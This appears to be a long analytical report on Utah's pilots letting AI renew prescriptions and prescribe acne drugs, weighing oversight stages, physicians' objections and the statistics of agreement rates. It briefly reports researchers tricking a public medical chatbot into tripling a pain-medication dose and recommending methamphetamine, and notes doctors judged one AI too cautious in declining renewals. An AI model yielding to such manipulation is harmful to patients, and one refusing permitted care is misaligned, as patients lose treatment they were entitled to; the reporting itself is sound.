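Nolla was already selling a service that combined AI with clinicians. The Utah pilot added permission for the AI's choice to take effect before a doctor had approved it. The Utah Department of Commerce had said that the AI in Doctronic's pilot "will not issue new prescriptions". Nolla's AI does issue them, so editors had good reason to see the acne pilot as AI taking on part of a doctor's job.

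Even critics of the pilot accept this description. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, argues that such tools should not practise medicine autonomously, an objection that would make little sense if the AI were only helping a doctor decide.

The word "replace" can also be fair for an individual patient. Suppose a woman with mild acne would have paid to see a dermatologist. In the third stage she uses the app instead, has no side effects and falls outside the monthly sample. No doctor has considered her case, and the AI has done what the dermatologist would have done. Her prescription still carries a physician's name and she can message a doctor, but no doctor helped choose the drug.

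The claim that "AI has become a doctor" is harder to defend. Utah did not give the software a medical licence, and a human physician remains the prescriber of record. Nolla's AI also has to hand a patient to somebody else if the problem turns out not to be acne, even though a doctor could treat it.

The most accurate wording had already appeared in July, when FOX 13 asked in its summary of Perrone's story whether AI was ready to take over "tasks" that only doctors had been able to perform. From the second stage on, Nolla's AI takes over one of those tasks, writing the first prescription for mild to moderate acne, while doctors keep the rest of the job.

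## What had doctors objected to in Utah's earlier AI prescription pilots?

Doctors had been objecting to AI prescriptions in Utah for nine months before Nolla announced its acne pilot. Many opposed the earlier pilots, which covered only renewals, mainly because a patient's health can change after the first prescription, and doctors often learn of the change when the patient asks for a renewal. Even some critics, though, considered renewals less risky than diagnosing a disease.

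### Two pilots for renewals

Adam Oskowitz, a vascular surgeon, and Matt Pavelle founded Doctronic in 2023. The company's prescription renewal service went live in Utah in mid-December 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026), and the state announced it on 6 January. The service covers about 190 drugs, including treatments for asthma, diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. It excludes controlled substances, injectables and drugs for attention deficit disorder.

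A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI compares the prescription with records from Surescripts, a national database of patients' medication histories. It then asks whether the drug still works, what side effects the patient has noticed, which other medicines they take and whether their health has changed. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise, it sends the case to a doctor.

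Under Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), doctors approve renewals for the first 250 patients in advance, review those for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then check 5–10% each month. News reports in January described a stricter first stage. Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*, reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of drug, and that Oskowitz expected a 10% random sample after that. The Office of AI Policy now also counts by drug group. The list attached to the agreement has nine groups. If the office uses those groups, doctors would have to approve 2,250 prescriptions before supervision had eased for every drug.

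Utah approved a second pilot in April, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. The pilot lets Legion Health's AI renew psychiatric drugs, but only for stable patients who already have a treatment plan with a psychiatrist and have not been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. The AI must hand the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human.

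| | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | About 190, for many conditions | Maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants; no antipsychotics or benzodiazepines |
| Prior review | First 250 patients in the agreement; now 250 prescriptions per drug group | First 250 requests |
| Retrospective review | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Sample review | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample |
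| Agreement rate needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | Above 98%, then above 99% |

The Legion figures come from the Utah Department of Commerce. They set a demanding standard for the AI, with no more than four disagreements from reviewing doctors in the first 250 requests.

Some psychiatrists nevertheless asked what problem the Legion pilot would solve, according to a Verge article reposted as Feedbagel's *Utah Pilot Program Allows AI Chatbot to Prescribe Psychiatric Medications*. Physicians also warned that it was unlikely to bring care to the people who need it. The eligibility rules support that doubt. The state justified the pilot by citing as many as 500,000 residents without adequate mental health care, but patients who already have a psychiatrist are unlikely to be among them. The pilot could help those residents only if psychiatrists used the time they saved to take on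 new patients.

### Why a renewal may need a doctor

Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the Medical Licensing Board, gave Perrone the example of blood thinners, which were on Doctronic's list. Even if the first prescription was right, renewing it can be dangerous when the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer or another source of internal bleeding. Smith, who was speaking only for himself, said he often finds that patients' medical history or situation has changed when he sees them after six months.

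The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote in a June letter that a refill request may be a chance to spot a worsening condition or a complication of the drug. The American Medical Association (AMA) told Perrone that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". Its chief executive, Whyte, told Nolan that even routine care requires someone who can recognise "when something isn't routine at all".

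Doctronic's AI does ask about changes in the patient's health, so the disagreement is partly about how much questions can reveal. Patients cannot report a decline in kidney function that they have not noticed. Drug Topics (2026), a trade publication for pharmacists, reported the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the AI cannot. Medical Economics (2026) reported Oskowitz's argument that, within narrow limits, the AI can be more thorough than a rushed visit. He may well be right about the interview, since software can ask every question every time, but the AI would still lack any measurement that nobody had taken.

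Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford Medicine, told Managed Healthcare Executive that he did not think renewing prescriptions was "necessarily a risky or even impressive task". He welcomed anything that keeps people on long-term drugs when they cannot get an appointment. But he feared that AI would become the default for people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for those on low incomes, while wealthier patients kept their doctors. He also wondered whether a company that sells to insurers would put patients' health or drug spending first.

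State officials answered that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the critics implied. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy pointed out that clinicians covering for a colleague often approve queues of requests with little individual review, and that telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met. A Utah pharmacist may also give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. This answers the claim that doctors now reassess every patient at every renewal better than it answers doctors who think they should.

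The Office also conceded that a patient's past records are most useful in chronic disease, which Doctronic's drugs mostly treat, and that an emergency doctor or a pharmacist at least meets the patient. It recommended that Doctronic encourage new patients to share their health records or take a free telehealth appointment, and record why any refuse. It did not make this a requirement, partly because an estimated 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might have no records to share.

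Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive that a patient's regular doctor gets no alert when the AI renews a drug, although the renewal appears in Surescripts. He leaves it to patients to tell their doctors. A doctor who relies on refill requests to decide when to reassess a patient might not notice that the requests have stopped. Doctronic limits the number of consecutive renewals so that patients still see a clinician occasionally.

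### Access and cost

Margaret Busse, who heads the Utah Department of Commerce, told Nolan she hoped the pilot would show where AI can safely handle low-risk medical work, lower costs and increase access. Delays in renewing a prescription can also cause harm. The Office cited an estimate that 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed.

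Only some of those deaths could be related to renewals. Pavelle has put the share at about 30%, but he has explained that figure in two ways. He told Managed Healthcare Executive that it reflects people's inability to get a prescription renewed. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, he attributed it to "friction" in general, including patients who cannot afford the medicine. AI renewals don't lower drug prices, so Doctronic could claim less benefit under the second explanation.

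After about three months, the Utah Department of Commerce had no robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about things such as the convenience of a service that works around the clock and in several languages. It had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases.

### The evidence for Doctronic's AI

Before the launch, Doctronic's main evidence was its own researchers' study of 500 urgent-care telehealth cases. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Its leading diagnosis matched in 81%, and where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged the AI's better 36.1% of the time. Utah officials told Medical Economics that the study had helped them decide to go ahead.

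The study did not test renewals. Urgent care patients usually have a new complaint, while someone renewing a prescription may have taken the same drug for years, and the danger is that something has changed since it was first prescribed. The paper had also not been independently reviewed, Perrone reported. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

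Whyte instead objected that even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale. A 99.2% match rate means four mismatches in 500 cases, or 160 in 20,000 renewals. Not every mismatch is the AI's mistake, since the clinician may be wrong. But Doctronic expected tens of thousands of patients in its first year, so people would be hurt even if only a few of the mismatches were dangerous.

In his April essay on Utah's "flawed regulatory playbook", Bressman objected that companies there choose their own benchmarks, persuade regulators that these are good enough and promise to study the results later. Human doctors, by contrast, must complete years of training, supervised practice and exams before they may treat patients alone. He compared Utah's approach with American medicine before the Flexner Report of 1910, which exposed how uneven the country's medical schools were. He would rather license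 AI under common national standards, with tests for its particular weaknesses, such as inventing facts or telling users what they want to hear.

Bressman does not oppose AI prescribing, and he called refills "ripe for automation". Utah could reply that its first phase is the kind of supervised practice he wants, because doctors approve every renewal while the AI is being tested. The strength of that reply depends on how carefully the doctors review the renewals.

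Public Citizen (2026) doubted that doctors would keep reviewing the AI's recommendations carefully. It wrote in May that professionals who handle many cases come under pressure to approve such recommendations quickly, and that supervision can turn into "rubber-stamp approval". It wanted companies to document when doctors override the AI. Public Citizen's Steinbrook had already called the pilot "a dangerous first step toward more autonomous medical practice". The Utah Academy of Family Physicians saw a willingness to proceed "without the necessary guardrails" and without accepting that humans still need to be involved.

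The first results from real renewals came out in May and covered five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. For the rest, the first doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. The rate rises to 97% if approval by either doctor counts, but the second review could only raise it, because nobody rechecked the cases the first doctor had approved. The 91% is the better figure to compare with other pilots, and it is below both the 98% that Legion needs and the 95% that Nolla needs.

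Most of the disagreements seem to have been mild. State officials told the licensing board, in slides titled State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Doctors judged the AI too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew a drug. The Department of Commerce had received no reports of serious safety incidents in the first three months.

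All these doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent review. They also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the reviewer might have agreed with the renewal, and the case would have counted as a success. This is a good reason to accept the American College of Physicians' argument that agreement rates alone do not establish safety.

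Security researchers also tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The Utah service has some separate safeguards and cannot renew controlled substances, so the test is weak evidence of how it would handle an honest patient who wants more of a blood pressure drug.

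### The licensing board asks for a halt

Doctronic had expected the state's medical board to play a part. It wrote in its proposal that the pilot would let the board learn from the experience, and it promised to share the results. But the board's members learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. Smith told Perrone that he and his colleagues found out from the news in January.

In March, Boyd, of the Office of AI Policy, attended a board meeting. Several members complained that the company was refilling prescriptions without seeing the patients, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). Smith later summed up the state's message as "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it."

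Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter to the Office on 20 April (Perrone's story puts it in March). The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that every refill requires a fresh assessment to adjust the dose, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and make sure the medicine still works. Without one, they wrote, patients could stay on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". They also objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting them, and suggested that financial motives had overridden patient safety. They recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion.

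The state refused the next day. Boyd and Mark Steinagel, the director of the Division of Professional Licensing, replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Their main reason was that a licensed physician still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the Office could cancel the pilot at any time and that the state had no stake in any company's finances. They reminded the members that the board's role is advisory and, in a footnote, that letters like theirs may come only out of public meetings.

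This was a reasonable answer to the request for an immediate halt, because patients face less danger than the word "autonomous" suggests if a doctor approves every renewal. But the board objected to the idea of renewing drugs without a doctor's assessment, and the state planned to remove its main safeguard. In June, the American College of Physicians wrote to the board, acknowledging the reviews in the first phase and urging it to oppose any move beyond them without independent evidence that the AI was safe.

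The two sides started to cooperate. Boyd and Steinagel had invited the board to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals, and in August Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that his office had set up a joint working group with the board. Doctronic's pilot was then still in its first phase, seven months after the announcement.

### Which drugs came off the list

The board did not get the suspension it sought, but criticism from its members and the state's pharmacy board changed the list of drugs. On 6 May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide and any other drugs of its type. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms.

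Accounts differ on how many drugs were removed. The state's slides for the board mention one, while Perrone reported "several", including one for irregular heartbeats. That one is almost certainly flecainide, the only drug included on the original list to treat an abnormal heart rhythm. Outside experts had already persuaded the state to drop several drugs before the launch, and Perrone's count may include those.

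The Office proposed stricter conditions for the blood thinners that worried Smith (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel) rather than removing them. Before each refill, the AI would ask about bleeding, stroke symptoms, new painkillers and planned surgery, and any "yes" would send the patient to a doctor. Patients would also need recent laboratory results, a doctor's visit after about 90 days and then a review twice a year. The Office wanted similar visits for people on long-term prednisone, a steroid, and a blood test for those on chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

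For these drugs, the Office had largely accepted the board's argument that someone needs to reassess the patient. Its proposals also undercut one of its defences of the pilot. It had argued that requiring access to health records would add little safety because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it now wanted laboratory results for several drugs still on the list.

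### From renewals to a first acne prescription

Nolla's AI makes the diagnosis itself, so a wrong diagnosis would make every later step go wrong too. Whyte's point about recognising when a case isn't routine therefore matters more for Nolla than it did for Doctronic. Bressman conceded only that refills carry less risk than diagnosis, and Downing's reassurance was about renewals, so neither applies to the acne pilot.

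Doctronic's own study suggests why the difference matters, since its AI matched clinicians far more often on treatment than on diagnosis. That gap may not apply to Nolla, whose AI checks photographs for a single condition rather than diagnosing the full range of urgent care complaints. Someone who has taken a drug for two years also knows whether they tolerate it, while an acne patient getting a first prescription may not know how their skin will react.

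The objections about dangerous drugs are much weaker for acne. Little of a cream such as tretinoin reaches the bloodstream, and patients can see the irritation it usually causes. They don't need a kidney test before using it. Missing health records matter less for the same reason, except when a patient does not disclose a pregnancy. People with an addiction also have no reason to trick an AI into prescribing an acne drug such as azelaic acid.

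The board's worry that patients will stay on outdated treatment still applies to Nolla to some extent. Long use of an antibiotic such as clindamycin can breed resistant bacteria without causing symptoms the patient would report. Nolla's weekly check-ins give its AI more chances to detect a lack of progress than a 90-day renewal would, but they are not a doctor's assessment.

Speed also matters less for acne. A patient who runs out of a blood thinner can have a stroke within days, so a quick renewal may prevent serious harm. Someone who waits a month for tretinoin has another month of acne, which can be distressing and leave scars but is very unlikely to be fatal.

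## How did doctors, the company and state officials respond to the acne pilot?

The American Medical Association (AMA) objected within a day of Nolla's announcement. Its chief executive, John Whyte, argued that such tools should not practise medicine autonomously. The evidence for this is one paraphrased sentence in a Ground News summary, which Responsibility2nd reposted on Free Republic on 6 October 2026. The summary does not name the publication that carried Whyte's remarks. It could be Bloomberg, but that is a guess.

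The paraphrase is too short to show why Whyte objects. He may believe that software should never treat patients by itself, or only that current software is not good enough. The word "autonomously" limits his stated objection to AI that acts by itself, so it applies to Nolla's pilot from stage two. In stage one, the AI only helps doctors.

When Utah let an AI renew prescriptions in January, Whyte said that even routine care needs someone who can recognise an exception. According to the Ground News summary, the AI in Nolla's pilot must hand a case to a doctor if it cannot "confidently select a treatment". But the rule does not require a referral if the AI confidently mistakes rosacea, a different skin disease that also causes red bumps on the face, for acne.

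News searches found no statement about the pilot from the American Academy of Dermatology or from any individual dermatologist.

Sunil's October article about the acne pilot quoted Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania on "giving something that is not human a medical license". Bressman had said this to the Associated Press in July, before the pilot, about Doctronic's renewals. Sunil introduced the quotation as part of the argument over that earlier programme, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for criticism of Nolla.

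### Access and waiting times

Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, argued for the pilot mainly on the grounds of access to care. In a press release that Sunil quoted, he wrote that AI will matter most when it "helps people get care they otherwise would not receive". He added that he grew up with a doctor in the family and that millions of people have no such help within reach. ABC News reported that the company's blog post called this "the access gap".

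Wenus's statement is strongest for people who would otherwise use a supermarket cream or nothing at all, because even an imperfect AI could leave them better off. Whyte's objection has more force for people who would have waited for a dermatologist, because they give up a specialist's judgement to save time and money. Asking each patient at sign-up what they would have done without the app would show the state which benefit the pilot brings.

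Nolla has cited an average wait of 36 days to see a dermatologist in the United States, according to Athletech News. The wait in Utah may differ. The same article reported that patients of Nolla's earlier service, in which clinicians reviewed the treatment plans, could get a diagnosis and a prescription within hours.

| Route to an acne prescription | Price | Doctor's part | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
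| Dermatologist's office | $150 to $300 a visit | Diagnoses and prescribes | 36 days' wait on average |
| Nolla's earlier service | $59 a month, with topical drugs | Clinicians review treatment plans | Hours |
| Utah pilot, stage one | $4.99 a month | Two doctors approve in advance | 10 to 15 minutes, plus the reviews |
| Utah pilot, from stage two | $4.99 a month if the price holds | Review comes afterwards | 10 to 15 minutes |

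Nolla had therefore cut the wait from weeks to hours while clinicians still reviewed treatment plans. Letting the AI issue prescriptions directly saves only the remaining few hours, which matter little to someone with mild acne. The 36-day wait is a good reason to offer online dermatology but does little to justify removing prior review. Nolla could answer that the number of available doctors limits how many patients a service with prior review can treat. That is a fair point, but it concerns the supply and cost of doctors' time more than the patient's wait.

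### What $4.99 buys

The Ground News summary compared the $4.99 monthly subscription with typical visits costing $150 to $300. A year's subscription costs $59.88, and 30 months cost about as much as one $150 visit. That is a large saving for an uninsured patient, but many insured patients would save less because they pay only part of the bill for a visit. The summary gives no source for its range of visit prices.

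Nolla's $4.99 price is even harder to compare with the company's earlier $59 price, which covered daily skin scans and topical drugs shipped to the patient. KSL described the $4.99 as a subscription, and patients may have to pay for the drug separately. ABC News reported that Nolla called $4.99 a discounted rate, so the company may raise it.

Nolla charged $4.99 from the first week, when it needed two doctors for every prescription, so the low price cannot yet come from saving on doctors. The company was probably losing money on those patients, which a start-up with investors can afford for a hundred people. It is unclear whether $4.99 would cover the costs of a larger service, and the argument that the service improves access depends on the price staying low.

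Nolla could make money from advertising. Its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy bans the sale of patients' data but lets the company advertise particular products to people in Utah who are using the AI. Nolla must label each advertisement clearly and disclose any business tie to the seller. There is no sign that it plans to advertise. If it did, a patient who had just received a diagnosis from the app might give a paid suggestion for a face wash too much weight, even if it was labelled.

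### Low-risk drugs, and plans for others

Fadul told KSL that acne was "a good place to start" because topical prescriptions treat it quite well. In its post, the company described acne treatment as well understood, low risk and supported by decades of clinical evidence. According to TechSpot, Wenus said the adverse effects of the eight drugs on the AI's list are limited to local irritation or dryness.

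This is roughly right for most patients, but too sweeping. Utah bars the AI from prescribing to anyone who is pregnant or has a known reason to avoid a drug, and these rules suggest that dry skin is not the only possible harm. The drugs' good record also comes from patients whom a clinician had examined and diagnosed. A cream that is safe for acne may be the wrong treatment for another condition, and the harm would then come from delaying the right one.

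The low-risk argument also does not cover everything the company hopes to do. Fadul hopes to lower the age limit to 13, which would open the service to teenagers, the age group most likely to have acne. Besides the urinary tract infections and influenza he mentioned, KSL reported that Nolla is exploring birth control, which it does not currently prescribe. The company built its technology for a wider market from the start. Athletech News reported that it had trained the system on more than a million dermatology cases across 1,600 conditions.

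The safety record for acne would not apply to any of these uses. Doctors usually treat urinary infections with oral antibiotics. Some contraceptive pills raise the risk of blood clots, so a prescriber needs to know about smoking, migraines and blood pressure, which a face scan does not reveal. Nolla would also need a signed amendment or a new agreement for each use.

Like Nolla, Doctronic has looked beyond its first permission. Fortune (2026) reported in January that its co-founders hoped to move from renewals to new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics, if their pilot proved safe. Doctors who oppose autonomous prescribing therefore have a reason to object while the drugs are still mild creams. If they wait for a riskier drug, Nolla and the state will be able to cite acne as a precedent. Nolla can reasonably reply that a cautious regulator should start with acne because the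 drugs are mild, and base the next step on the results.

### The state's case

Zach Boyd, the director of the Office of AI Policy, presented a wider healthcare initiative at a news conference on 5 October, the day Nolla announced its pilot. The office had signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and other organisations to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The two health systems make the wider initiative more credible, but their contracts cover their own tools and are not evidence that either supports Nolla's.

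Boyd gave KSL much the same reasons as the company and added the shortage of health workers. He was more tentative about the solution, saying that the pilot lets the state assess whether Nolla's business model "could be beneficial". Fadul sounded more confident, telling KSL that Nolla had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases and that the pilot was "just a chance to do it live".

Nolla can fail the pilot on safety, because the pilot advances only if the company meets set targets. The published conditions set no targets for access or price, so Nolla could pass every stage without showing that any patient got care they would otherwise have lacked.

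The monthly reports may not fill this gap. Boyd described them as covering "things like the number of patients that they've served" and any outcomes the company has observed. A count of patients shows demand for the service, but not where those patients would otherwise have gone. Outcomes are more useful, but Nolla can observe them only in patients who keep using the app. Someone who gets a bad rash, stops the cream and cancels the subscription may never appear in the figures. Outside auditors checking the company's records would not find problems that patients never reported.

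The pilot saves a substantial amount of doctors' time only in stage three, so the relief Boyd hopes for from the shortage of workers depends on the step that Whyte opposes. A compromise that kept prior review permanently would satisfy the AMA's objection, but it would save little of doctors' time.

### What the licensing board's part answers

Boyd also told KSL that members of Utah's medical licensing board had helped develop the acne pilot. This answered, at least in effect, the board's complaint about Doctronic's pilot. The January launch of Doctronic's pilot had "blindsided" the board, in the words of The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor*, and in April most board members asked the state to halt that pilot.

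On consultation, the state has changed its practice, since board members could comment on Nolla's plan before any patient used the app.

Boyd's statement does not show that the board approved the pilot. KSL did not report how many board members took part, what they recommended or whether Nolla accepted their recommendations. Members who preferred that the AI never prescribe alone could still have helped make the pilot safer, for example by pushing for two reviewing doctors instead of one.

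The April letter also said that every refill requires a fresh assessment of the patient, a medical objection that consultation cannot resolve. An initial prescription needs an assessment at least as much, because nobody has yet made the diagnosis. If the signatories meant an assessment by a clinician, stage two of the acne pilot does not meet this requirement. They may accept an exception for creams, which are safer than many of the drugs on Doctronic's list, but Boyd did not mention one to KSL.

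### HealthDay's report of 4 November

A month after the launch, HealthDay reported that Utah's decision was "sparking debate over safety and oversight", according to the summary of Vohnoutka's article. The summary does not identify either side.

Utah's programme was already in dispute by 6 October, when Vaidya (2026) called it "controversial" in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. Vaidya, who writes for the trade publication Healthcare Dive, reported that three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. That overstates the autonomy of Nolla's pilot, in which doctors keep reading a sample. Sunil, also writing on 6 October, placed the acne pilot within a "growing debate" over AI in medicine.

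TechSpot had also raised a safety concern, citing a man who poisoned himself after ChatGPT advised him to replace table salt with sodium bromide. The comparison is not close, because ChatGPT can suggest any substance, while Nolla's AI must choose from eight drugs or pass the case on. The likelier danger is that it will prescribe an ordinary cream to the wrong patient.

In its summary, HealthDay credited the acne decision with "sparking" debate, tying the two more closely than Vaidya or Sunil had. Whyte's objection supports that link, but much of the argument over safety and oversight had begun with Doctronic in January.

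HealthDay's headline is accurate at any stage of the pilot. Its subheading says Utah allows the app to diagnose acne and "send prescriptions straight to pharmacies", but whether that is accurate depends on the timing. Stage two could not have begun before 2 November, two days before the article appeared.

The subheading fairly describes what Utah has authorised. But if the pilot was still in stage one that week, two doctors had to approve each prescription before it reached a pharmacy, so none went "straight" there. The subheading was true of that week only if Nolla had kept almost exactly to the fastest timetable.

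### Facts, and who may practise medicine

Better evidence could narrow some of these disagreements. Wenus and the AMA could learn from the pilot how often the AI misses a case that needs a doctor, if someone checks the cases in which it was confident. Following up with patients who leave the app would test the claim that the drugs cause only irritation and dryness. Testing the access argument would require a survey of what patients would have done without the app, and results at the undiscounted price.

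Whether software may practise medicine at all is a separate question from how accurate it is. If the AI agreed with doctors in all of its first 600 cases, Bressman, who wants AI to meet standards comparable to those for human doctors, could treat that as progress towards a licence. A doctor who thinks only a person may take charge of a patient would have no reason to change position, because that objection doesn't depend on the error rate. Whyte's one reported sentence is compatible with either view.

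Utah has not settled whether an AI is entitled to practise medicine, since the agreement relaxes the licensing rules for only one company and for a limited time. Wenus spoke of expanding access "responsibly", and Fadul spoke of handing difficult patients to clinicians. In these statements, they argued that this AI can treat mild acne, not that an AI is entitled to practise medicine. The pilot's results can test their claim without settling the broader question.

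## How strong is the evidence that the AI prescribes acne drugs safely?

When the pilot began, Nolla said that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of its AI's treatment recommendations and that it had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases. Neither figure shows how often the AI is right that a patient has acne. The pilot is unlikely to cause serious harm, but mainly because the drugs are mild.

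### Where the company's figures come from

The 96% figure appeared in the news summary reposted on Free Republic. ASCO AI in Oncology attributed it to Nolla, which said that licensed clinicians had agreed with the AI in "real-world cases". It is therefore the company's claim, which neither Bloomberg nor another outlet established. The figure of 10,000 cases comes from Fadul, who told KSL that Nolla's approach had been "thoroughly mapped out and rigorously processed". Neither article gives the number of clinicians, describes the patients or mentions a published study.

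It is also unclear whether the 96% comes from those 10,000 cases. If it does, clinicians disagreed with the AI up to 400 times, and the margin of error is less than half a percentage point. But a large sample cannot correct for a lenient comparison, so it matters more who the clinicians were, whether they saw the AI's answer before giving their own, and which patients the cases came from.

The phrase "real-world cases" suggests that the cases came from Nolla's existing service, in which clinicians oversee the AI's treatment plans. Nolla Health (2025) described itself in its US launch announcement as a Norwegian start-up that had treated more than 50,000 patients abroad. If the test used those patients' records, the clinicians probably worked for Nolla and saw the AI's plan before they judged it, and many of the patients may have been light-skinned. This is a guess, which the company could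 confirm or correct by publishing a page on its methods.

An agreement rate also depends on which cases it excludes. Doctronic's 91% excludes the 28% of renewal requests that its AI passed to a human, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Nolla's figure covers the AI's "treatment recommendations", which presumably also excludes patients it handed to a clinician. Excluding these cases is a fair way to measure the prescriptions patients would get. However, an AI can raise its agreement rate by passing on more of the difficult cases, so the rate means little without the share of cases it escalated.

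### Why agreement is not the same as a correct diagnosis

Doctors can agree with the AI's prescription even when its diagnosis is wrong. Azelaic acid treats both acne and rosacea, so an AI that mistook rosacea for acne could still choose a drug that the reviewing doctor accepts. Disagreement also doesn't always mean the AI made an error, because two doctors could reasonably start the same patient on different drugs, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid.

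Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that in Doctronic's study of urgent care, the company's AI matched clinicians far more often on treatment than on diagnosis. Nolla has not published a separate figure for diagnosis, so readers cannot tell whether its AI has a similar gap.

Agreement also doesn't show whether the patient's skin improves. Acne creams usually take six to twelve weeks to work, but the first stage of the pilot may end after four. Nolla could therefore be allowed to prescribe without prior review before anyone knows whether the first patients got better. The weekly check-ins could later show whether they did, if the company reports how many patients improved and counts those who stopped using the app.

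Even experts differ when they grade acne from photographs. *Development and accuracy of an artificial intelligence algorithm for acne grading from smartphone photographs* (Seité et al., 2019) compared an AI's grade for each patient with the majority grade of three dermatologists. The two matched in 68% of cases. Image models have improved greatly since 2019, so this figure is a poor guide to Nolla's system. The study's method is more useful, because it compares the AI with several specialists instead of one doctor who may have seen the AI's answer.

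The order matters because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read breast X-rays alongside a score they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the right score about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, the rate fell from about 80% to 20%. Reading a mammogram differs from looking at acne, but a doctor who approves dozens of routine acne plans is at least as tempted to go along with the AI.

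Nolla could avoid this problem in its first stage with little extra work by having each of the two doctors write down a diagnosis and a treatment before seeing the AI's. The company would then learn how often the doctors agree with each other, which is the natural benchmark for the AI. Utah already has such a comparison for Doctronic. If two doctors choose the same acne drug for only 85% of patients, but agree with the AI's choice 96% of the time after seeing it, the AI's choice probably influenced them.

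### Skin tone

The redness of acne is harder to see on brown or black skin, and the dark marks that pimples leave are often more noticeable than the pimples. An AI trained mostly on light-skinned faces might therefore underestimate how severe the acne is or mistake old marks for active acne.

Other AI systems for dermatology have had this weakness. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), Daneshjou and colleagues tested how well three systems separated malignant from benign skin conditions in 656 images. The systems did worse on dark skin than on light skin. Training them further on the more varied images closed the gap, so a developer with the right data can fix the problem. Nolla may have done so, but neither of its figures is broken down by skin tone.

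The pilot's target would not reliably reveal such a gap either. Suppose ten of the first 100 patients have dark skin, and doctors reject the AI's plan for four of them but for nobody else. The overall agreement rate would be 96%, enough to pass, despite a 40% rejection rate among dark-skinned patients. With only ten people in the group, that 40% would also be a rough estimate.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* asks applicants which vulnerable people can use the product. Its examples include minors, pregnant patients and people who do not speak English. They don't include skin tone, though an applicant could mention it. The Utah Department of Commerce wrote that in Doctronic's pilot, the state collected the main safety figures first and left effects on specific groups of patients for later. That order makes sense for blood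 pressure pills, but skin tone is part of the main safety question for an AI that works from photographs of faces.

### What the pilot's targets can show

Doctors must agree with the AI in at least 95% of cases before the pilot can advance. If they agree in exactly 95 of the first 100, the rate over many more patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98% (a 95% confidence interval), because chance affects which 100 patients sign up.

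The same luck affects whether the AI passes. The table shows how likely it is to reach the target in 100 cases, depending on how often doctors would agree with it in the long run.

| Long-run agreement rate | Chance of at least 95 agreements in 100 cases |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6% |
| 93% | 29% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 96% | 79% |
| 98% | 98% |

The target works well for screening out a poor system, but much less well for distinguishing one that falls slightly short of the standard from one that meets it. An AI at 93% would pass more than a quarter of the time, and one at 96%, about the rate Nolla reports, would fail about one time in five.

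The result also depends on how Nolla counts cases in which the two doctors differ. If each doctor rejects five of 100 plans, and never the same one, only 90 have both doctors' approval. The company would pass if it averaged the doctors' verdicts and fail if it required both to approve a plan. In Doctronic's first results, a similar choice changed the figure from 91% to 97%.

A second condition is that no patient suffers a serious adverse event. By a statistical rule of thumb, if none of *n* patients has such an event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by *n*. That is 3% for 100 patients and 0.6% for 500. If Nolla later treated 50,000 people, a rate of 0.6% would mean 300 serious events. The real rate for acne creams is almost certainly far lower, but doctors know this from decades of experience with the drugs, and 500 patients are too few to show it.

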